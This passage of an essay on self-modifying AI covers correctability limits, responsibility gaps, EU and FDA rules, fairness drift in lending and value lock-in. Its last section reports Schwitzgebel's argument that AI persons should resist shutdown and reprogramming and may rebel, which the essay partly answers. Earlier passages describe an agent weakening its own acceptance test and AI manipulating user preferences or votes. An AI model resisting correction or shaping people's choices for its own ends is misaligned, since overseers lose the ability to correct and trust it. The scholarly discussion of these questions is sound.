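Developers can restore a deleted rule, but they may also need to teach an agent something new. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a "utility-learning tension", in which an edit can raise an agent's score while weakening the conditions it needs to learn reliably from limited evidence.

Suppose an agent sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial at each point. For ten examples at different points, a polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels, including random ones. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves its score can therefore get all ten right without learning anything that helps it classify new points.

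People's corrections can fail in the same way. If they correct an agent in ten cases, it can, if flexible enough, treat those cases as exceptions and otherwise behave as before. Wang and colleagues argue that this could make an agent impossible to correct even if it had no wish to resist.

The formal result uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of flexibility. For a family of prediction rules, it is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Let *G* contain every prediction rule the agent could reach through edits that it would accept. Wang and colleagues prove that *G* is learnable if and only if there is a finite number *K* such that

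VC(*G*) ≤ *K*

Here "learnable" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from. With *m* examples, the learner's error is at most about √(*K*/*m*) above the lowest possible in *G*, ignoring constants and the confidence term. If *K* doubles, the agent needs about twice as many examples for the same guarantee.

The limit on VC dimension has to apply to all the prediction rules the agent can reach by modifying itself, not just to those in each version. A version with only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but if the agent can replace that rule with any other, its flexibility has no limit.

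Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if the new version improves by a set margin on separate examples and stays within a family of models whose flexibility people have capped in advance. With high probability, each accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least an amount τ. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten edits.

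The theorem assumes that examples are independent and come from a fixed source, which is rarely true of an agent that chooses what to do next. It also concerns worst-case guarantees, and large neural networks often learn well without them, so losing such a guarantee doesn't mean that correction will fail. On a computer with fixed memory, *K* is always finite, but it may be too large for the available examples to guarantee anything useful. Developers would also need a reliable way to measure a complex agent's flexibility. Even then, the cap wouldn't protect a safety rule that the examples never test.

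The guarantee also requires that the agent can't weaken the acceptance test. Wang and colleagues suggest making the test unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring any edit to the test to preserve the cap. They don't claim to have solved the problem that each new safeguard needs protection too. Developers are already starting to let these systems change parts that used to be fixed. *Hyperagents* includes preliminary experiments in which the system also improves how it chooses parents.

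## Who is responsible for what an AI does after it has changed itself?

A self-improving agent might drop a safety rule that no person decided to remove, and then harm somebody. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that blaming anyone in such cases can be unjust. On this view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened. When a machine changes its own rules, its makers and users know less about its behavior and have less control over it.

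### How the gap opens

With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, and anyone who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with a candle can't blame the candle maker unless the candle exploded.

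Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover gathered the misleading data itself, on Mars. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child.

Programmers have lost control of their programs in stages. They can read and correct a program written line by line, but they can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it. A system that keeps learning in use also changes after the tests, and it has to make mistakes to learn. Matthias sees the greatest loss of control in genetic programming, where programs evolve by variation and selection and the designer has built a machine that programs itself. Today's self-improving agents are close to this.

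The loss is greater if the machine's values can change too, because its makers then can't even predict what it will be trying to do.

### Responsibility for releasing the system

Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point. It deserves more weight. Matthias also says statistics about a machine's performance don't help to assign responsibility, because they can't guarantee that it won't make errors. But someone who throws bricks off a roof is responsible for the injuries even without knowing whom the bricks will hit. A company that expects one harmful rewrite a year for every 1,000 copies of its software, and sells 5,000 copies, can expect about five a year, and it can decide whether that is acceptable before it sells any.

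This kind of responsibility doesn't require the system's values to be stable. Instability is one of the risks the company should have considered, so releasing a system without knowing whether its values will last makes the company more blameworthy. The company's defence, however, may well depend on stability, because careful testing before the sale does little to excuse harm done by a version that didn't exist at the time.

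A responsibility gap can remain even when releasing the system was justified. Matthias thinks modern societies can't do without learning machines, since simpler machines couldn't handle tasks such as traffic control. If the benefits are large and a company has taken every reasonable precaution, it may have done nothing wrong even if someone gets hurt.

### Responsibility for supervising it

People who leave a changing system unsupervised may also be to blame. Matthias objects that supervision is often impossible. A machine that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas is useful because no pathologist is available there, and nobody could direct 16 elevators in a 90-floor building in real time.

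But a reviewer who can't supervise every decision may still be able to supervise every change of rule. A system that makes 200 decisions a day might rewrite its rules once a month, and the reviewer could examine each rewrite before it took effect. If the reviewer looked only once a week, after rewrites had taken effect, a bad rule could affect 1,400 decisions before the review. So supervision can work even when the system's values change, if people can see the change in time and the system still accepts correction. A reviewer who had to approve rewrites without understanding them would be blamed for behavior they couldn't control, which is the injustice that worries Matthias.

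### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a gap in moral responsibility. Tigard argues against both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap, and regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, asking for their reasons or imposing a penalty, and one of these may be appropriate even when another is not.

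*Responsibility gaps and technology* connects the dispute to an older one about the importance of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible means deserving resentment, nobody will be responsible for some accidents. If it means having to explain what happened, compensate the victim and prevent a repetition, people can usually assign those duties, whether or not the machine's values were stable. Tigard is more convincing about these duties than about blame. Some philosophers think too many people are responsible, which can be a problem when each of them blames the others.

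### How the law treats a product that keeps changing

The EU AI Act regulates what companies must do before and after they put an AI system on the market, with the strictest rules for "high-risk" uses. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A system modified in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment. Recital 128 exempts changes that come from continued learning, if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed.

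The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Guidelines on substantial modification were still to come as of June 2026. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) found the Act poorly suited to general-purpose agents. The Act makes a company responsible if it turns a general system to a high-risk purpose, but an agent might drift into such a purpose without anyone choosing it.

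Measuring how much a system has changed is also difficult. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied ways to tell when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one, such as comparing its capabilities or its individual answers with the original's. A model's values could change while its capabilities stay the same, so comparing capabilities alone could miss the change.

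Compensation comes under a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects, even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, or from a substantial modification, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates has that control.

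The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, go further. The Council of the European Union's text states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is close to the idea of responsibility for release, and it reverses Matthias's argument, because unpredictability becomes a reason to hold the manufacturer liable.

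Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, but some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act, while the centre-right said that Europe needed less regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

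In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and introduce each one, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The plan doesn't settle who compensates an injured patient, which is largely a matter for state law.

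### A triage system that rewrites its own rule

Suppose a hospital uses software to decide how urgently emergency patients need a doctor. At first, everyone with chest pain sees a doctor within ten minutes. The software learns from past cases that patients under 40 with a normal first heart tracing are rarely in danger, and rewrites the rule to let them wait an hour. A 35-year-old having a heart attack waits 50 minutes and suffers permanent damage.

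Responsibility depends largely on whether the manufacturer had planned for the change. For example, it might have declared in advance that the software could adjust waiting times within certain limits, and tested those limits.

| | The plan covered the change | The plan didn't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | no new assessment | new assessment if the change affects compliance or the intended purpose |
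| EU Product Liability Directive | manufacturer pays if the software was defective | manufacturer pays if the software was defective |
| FDA | no new application | new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

The AI Act and the FDA's rules are both based on the assumption that somebody will assess an unplanned change before patients are exposed to it. Software that rewrites itself overnight exposes patients to such a change before anyone has assessed it. To comply, the manufacturer would have to block changes outside the plan or hold them for review.

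Planning matters less for compensation. The patient's injury doesn't prove that the software was defective. If the new rule harmed two patients a year but got five others to a doctor in time, a court would have to decide whether the public was entitled to expect safer software. The patient needn't explain how the software works. If proving a defect is excessively difficult, the patient need only show that one is likely, and the court will presume it exists unless the manufacturer rebuts that presumption.

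The manufacturer might reply that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. This is the directive's closest defence to Matthias's gap. Member states can restrict it, and it may be weak here anyway. It covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and somebody could have read the new rule once it existed, even if nobody could have foreseen the rewrite.

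If the change counts as a substantial modification, the ten-year limit on claims starts again. Under the recitals, a product counts as newly on the market from the moment continuous learning substantially modifies it. Software sold before 9 December 2026 might therefore come under the new directive if it rewrites itself after that date. If the hospital had removed the manufacturer's limits without permission, it might itself count as the manufacturer.

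A planned change can also cause harm through other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses the estimate to set alarms on the ward, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The first program's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. The alarms may then work less well, although nobody has changed the second program and the recalibration does not count as a substantial modification.

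None of these rules depends on whether the triage software's values changed. The patient has the same claim whether the software's goal was still to save as many lives as possible or had become only to shorten queues. The difference matters to the engineers who have to repair the software and to anyone who wants to blame the software itself.

### Could the AI itself be responsible?

EU product liability falls only on people and organisations, so the triage software can't be liable. Lawmakers could make AI systems legal persons, as companies are, but a company has assets and people who run it. Software with no assets couldn't pay the patient, and its manufacturer might use the software's legal status to avoid liability.

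Moral responsibility is harder to rule out. Matthias gives two accounts of judging a person responsible: either the person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or it is right to respond to them with attitudes such as resentment. A language model can explain itself when asked, but the experiment on deliberation and honesty suggested that its explanation may not give the real cause. As for resentment, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 discussion of autonomous weapons that only something that can be punished can be responsible, and that it is hard to see how a machine could be punished. This objection would weaken if some future AI could suffer or care about its own record.

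Self-modification also makes it harder to decide which version of a system to blame. One version of the triage software chose the new rule, and a later version applied it. People blame a drunk driver for the earlier decision to drink because the danger was foreseeable, but an agent can't foresee everything that a more capable successor will do. The responsibility gap that Matthias described between a maker and a machine can therefore also arise between the machine and its successor.

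### A promise the agent can delete

A promise gives another person a claim on what the promiser will do later, even if the promiser no longer wants to do it. To keep the promise, the promiser must still exist in some form, recognise the promise and be able to act on it. An agent that can edit its memory and goals could make itself unable to recognise the promise or act on it.

An agent can't cancel a promise by deleting it, because only the person who received the promise can release the agent from it. If Marian, who let her goal of painting a wall lapse overnight, had promised a neighbour that she would paint it, she would have wronged the neighbour. Similarly, an agent that knowingly erases a promise wrongs the person it made the promise to as soon as it makes the edit.

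A deposit can make a successor keep a promise that the agent made before changing itself. Suppose the agent deposits $150 with a third party and forfeits the money if it breaks a promise that would cost $100 to keep. A successor that has forgotten the promise but still wants money will keep the promise once somebody shows it the contract, but one that no longer cares about money won't. The other party therefore doesn't need the agent's commitment to be stable, as long as the agent still cares about something that other people can give or withhold. Otherwise, the other party needs a person or company to guarantee the promise, or a safeguard that the agent can't edit.

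If an agent that owes one day's work makes ten copies of itself, it is unclear whether each copy owes a day's work or whether one copy can do the work for all of them. The parties could settle this in the contract, which people making ordinary promises to each other have never had to do.

### Values the agent can't change

An AI with permanently fixed values may not be answerable for those values, although it might seem the ideal bearer of responsibility because it would always remain the same agent. Matthias requires a responsible agent to be able to form a decision freely and choose among alternatives. If a company installs a value and makes it impossible to revise, a complaint about that value belongs with the company.

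But people don't always excuse those who can't act otherwise. According to tradition, Martin Luther said "Here I stand, I can do no other" when he refused to recant, and few people take this as a denial of responsibility. Luther had reached his convictions by thinking about them, and could presumably have changed them if given a good enough reason. Human values also come partly from upbringing, which nobody chooses, so having values that came from outside can't be enough to excuse an agent. It seems to matter more whether the agent can recognise a good objection to its values and respond to it.

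An AI with fixed values might still be answerable for how it applied them. If the triage software could understand reasons but couldn't stop valuing lives equally, people could ask it why it had trusted a single normal heart tracing and expect it to do better, but they couldn't sensibly blame it for valuing lives equally. An agent that could also answer for its values would have to be able to revise them for good reasons, but unable to drop an obligation just because it had become inconvenient. Most people do this imperfectly, and nobody has shown how to build an AI that does it reliably.

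## Is it fair to fix an AI's values?

People who fix an AI's values make a choice for others. They bind the people the system will make decisions about, people who had no say in its values or aren't born yet, and the AI itself if it has moral standing. (Fairness here has its everyday meaning, unlike in the "fair decision problems" of the theorems about decision rules.)

### The people it decides about

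Two people with the same record who apply for a loan, one in March and one in October, can reasonably expect the same answer. Stable values help a lender's software decide both cases the same way, much as precedent makes courts predictable.

But a rule can stay the same while its effects change. Suppose the software approves everyone whose score is above a fixed threshold. In both group A and group B, it approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. At first, 70% of the applicants in each group would repay. Then an industry that employs many people in group B collapses, and the share of group B applicants who would repay falls to 40%.

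| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate among those who would default | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Approval rate among all applicants | 62% | 62% | 44% |
| Defaults among approved applicants | 10% | 10% | 27% |

Whether the rule has become unfair depends on the standard of fairness. The error rates are still equal, so a creditworthy applicant from either group has the same 80% chance of a loan. But the approval rates are now 18 percentage points apart, and far more of the borrowers in group B can't repay their loans. The lender could lower the threshold for group B until the approval rates matched, but the error rates would then differ.

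The example uses formulas from *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026). Asiaee and Aryan assume that when repayment rates change, people who would repay still look the same to the software as before, and so do people who would default. They prove that if a rule does better than chance in both groups, fixed thresholds can't give equal approval rates both before and after such a change, unless the changes in the two groups balance. In this example, they would balance only if group A's repayment rate also fell by 30 points.

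A lender with stable values may therefore have to change its rule. It has to move a threshold if it is committed to equal approval rates, but it can leave both thresholds alone if it is committed to equal error rates. Accepted standards can change too. American lenders once routinely discounted a wife's income when a couple applied for a mortgage. Software that had learned this practice could have applied it consistently to every couple and still been unfair.

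### What updates do to bias

Developers also change their models for reasons unrelated to fairness, and the models' biases can change as a result. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeatedly tested language models for bias in screening start-ups over 13 months. A model with the same name showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later. The successors of retired models had the same bias, but its size and form differed.

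Bias can change direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of job applications and found that an earlier bias towards White applicants had reversed. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by about 2 points, while the newer models favoured women or neither sex. Biases also do not shrink steadily. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared five generations of OpenAI models and found that biases often rebounded in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

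Freezing a model doesn't keep it fair either. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used data from 2013 to train models that predict complications after surgery. They then followed the models for ten years, over more than 1.5 million operations on US veterans. They left one version of each model alone and recalibrated another whenever its predictions drifted. Gaps between groups changed in both versions:

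- In the frozen model for hospital readmission, the difference in accuracy between women and men grew. Recalibration brought it back to almost its original size.
- The frozen model for pneumonia lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibration helped both groups but didn't close the gap.
- The frozen pneumonia model's risk estimates became less reliable for men, which brought them closer to the estimates for women. Recalibration helped men more and left a wider gap.

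In the last case, the gap narrowed only because the model got worse for men. A report that a gap has shrunk therefore means little unless it also shows how results changed for each group.

An audit may also misreport how much an update changed the gap between groups. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which the frozen model detects 50% of cases in both groups, while the updated one detects 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the gap has grown by 5 points. If an audit checks 500 cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, it will on average report growth of only about 3 points, because chance differences make the frozen model's zero gap look like a gap of about 2 points, which the audit subtracts from the new gap. Averaging over more periods doesn't remove the error. In one of the paper's simulated audits, two of the three methods compared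 showed the gap shrinking when it had grown by 2.1 points.

### When decisions change the people

A loan can pay for training that raises the borrower's income, or it can become a crushing debt. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, studied lending rules that give different weights to fairness and to the lender's losses. On past data, more fairness always meant worse results for the lender. But once they counted how each rule would change the applicants, some rules that gave fairness little weight did worse than fairer ones, even for the lender. However, a lender that aims for accurate decisions can also get better results because more people have become unable to repay, which makes it easier to be right about rejecting them.

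A lender may never discover that its lending rule is unfair, because it doesn't learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that data from past decisions can hide unfairness in this way from anyone who uses it to update the rule. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) found that gaps between groups can develop over generations even when the groups start out equal and the selection rules are fair.

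Retraining on such data can also amplify a bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive systems, which forecast where crime will happen, were less biased on average than the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. But their bias grew faster, so they might become more biased in the long run. In some simulations, the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies.

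People judged by such systems are probably best served by a stable standard of fairness and regular checks that the current rule still meets it. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), regular recalibration reduced gaps in approval rates without making predictions less accurate. Facchini recommends recording which version of a model gave each answer and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. With those records, a lender could find the people an old rule had wrongly turned down.

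### How values could last for millions of years

A lender's next manager can change its rules, but some choices might be permanent. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve many different values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

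The first step is to record the values in enough detail. The people who wrote the Bible left only a text, so nobody can ask them what they would think of a new technology. An AI system could spend years discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders, and people could then store the whole system and consult it about new questions.

The next step is to protect the record from damage, which digital error correction makes easy. Suppose each stored copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million, and with five, about once in 100 million. The same method works for calculations if several machines carry out each part and pass on the most common result. Storing copies in many places protects against earthquakes and other local disasters.

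The institution must then act on the values. Past regimes have depended on people, who have ambitions of their own, change their minds and die. AI systems could do all the essential work instead. Error correction wouldn't prevent these systems from changing their values as they learned, but Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also inform several copies in different ways and let them discuss the question. A majority vote would remove random drift, though not a flaw that all the copies shared. At the extreme, the institution could ban any thinking that might change its values, including philosophy.

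Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. The institution could then stop anyone from building a rival.

They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI the intended values, and they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by giving up progress altogether.

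### Today's mistakes or tomorrow's

Error correction preserves the moral mistakes in an AI's values as reliably as it preserves the rest of them. If the great powers of 1700 had been able to fix their values permanently, slavery might still be legal. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can never specify everything they care about, so any fixed set of values will leave out something that later generations consider important. Its example is an AI built in 2026 that gives too little weight to digital minds or the far future. By 2050, people might recognise the mistake but be unable to correct it. The people who would suffer most from such mistakes have no say in whether the values are fixed.

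Values might also become entrenched without anyone deciding to fix them. Language models learn from what people write, influence what people think, and then learn from what those people write next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that this loop could reinforce existing values and false beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant gains a user's trust by matching their past preferences. The user then relies on it more, and its growing influence keeps those preferences from changing.

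Leaving values open is also risky, because they may drift towards something worse, and a later group might then lock in its own values. Even if the chance of such a lock-in were only 1 in 1,000 each year, it would almost certainly happen within 10,000 years. Forethought therefore argues that some stability may be needed to keep bad values from being locked in later. This is a good reason to make a few protections permanent, such as basic rights and a ban on anyone seizing permanent control, but a much weaker reason to fix a complete set of values, which could contain many more mistakes.

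### Fixing a procedure instead

Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every change except those made through a few approved routes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would let later generations correct its values while protecting them from accidents and coups. The institution could also become more stable gradually, as people grew more confident about what they wanted.

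A procedure still favours some values over others. Somebody has to decide who votes, how large a majority is needed, and whether voters may abolish voting. Suppose, for illustration, that a temporary majority has a 10% chance of supporting a terrible change in any one vote. If a change has to pass three votes, far enough apart to be independent, the chance falls to 0.1%. But a good reform with a 60% chance in each vote would pass only 22% of the time, so the safeguard would also make old mistakes harder to correct.

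The AI must also have nothing to gain by influencing the result. Otherwise it might persuade people to vote for whatever is easiest for it, like the agent that could profit from talking its owner into lending out the books. People who aren't born yet still can't vote. A fixed procedure is fairer to them than fixed values mainly because it lets them change what they inherit.

### The AI itself

Some future AI systems might have interests of their own. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that an AI that didn't differ from humans in any morally relevant way would deserve similar moral consideration. Its creators would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they would be responsible for its existence.

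In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that an AI with a humanlike ability to reflect on its values should also have time and opportunity to explore them, and possibly to change them. They call the ability without the opportunity "a teasing half-gift". Their main example is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to dive into the Sun and send back data. It wants to do this from its first moment, enjoys it immensely, and believes it has chosen freely. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, encounters other ways of life, and eventually decides on the same mission. By then the two may be identical except for their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think only Second Probe has had a fair chance to make its values its own. They also argue that future minds may be wiser than ours.

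The philosopher Steve Petersen disagrees. He sees nothing wrong with creating AI servants that enjoy their work, provided that their desires would survive careful reflection.

It is also hard to say what freedom to reflect would mean for a mind whose first values all came from someone else. Second Probe judged other ways of life by values it already had, as every human child does. But Schwitzgebel and Garza ask only for a real opportunity to reconsider and don't require values to be free of outside influence.

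Time alone wouldn't give Sun Probe that opportunity. If it maximised a fixed utility function that counted only solar data, it could spend a century in a library and would use what it read to plan a better dive. Its designers would also have to make it able to respond to reasons against its mission, and in doing so they would decide which reasons could persuade it and how easily. Schwitzgebel and Garza don't settle whether an AI should be free to adopt abhorrent values. They compare the question to whether a society should forbid people to explore Nazi ideas or only discourage it.

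They admit that such an AI could be less useful and much more dangerous to humanity than one with fixed values. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) goes further and argues that an AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel if people oppress it. A soldier may admirably die to save a child, but dying to save the child's left hand would be a mistake. A perfectly safe AI would have to make both sacrifices. Schwitzgebel thinks AI persons should be inclined to resist shutdown and reprogramming, which is the opposite of corrigibility. He would make an exception if a safe and aligned superintelligence were the only way to save humanity.

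Schwitzgebel compares creators to parents, who accept that their children may reject what they were taught. But one rebellious adult seldom has much more power than other people, whereas a developer could be running a million copies of an AI, all of which had adopted the same new values. This is a strong reason to limit what the AI can do, but a weaker reason to stop it from thinking. People could let an AI examine its values and argue for changing them, but require human approval before any change took effect. That would address much of the concern about reflection, but it would not meet Schwitzgebel's demand that a mistreated AI be able to rebel.

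Developers could avoid the conflict by building only systems that clearly lack moral standing. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend not creating any AI whose standing is unclear, since people would have to risk either wronging it or sacrificing human interests for something that has no interests. This policy would be very restrictive, because experts disagree about which systems could be conscious, and Schwitzgebel doesn't expect an answer within 20 years. If developers build systems with unclear standing anyway, giving them a way to object to their values would have little downside, even if they turn out to have no interests.
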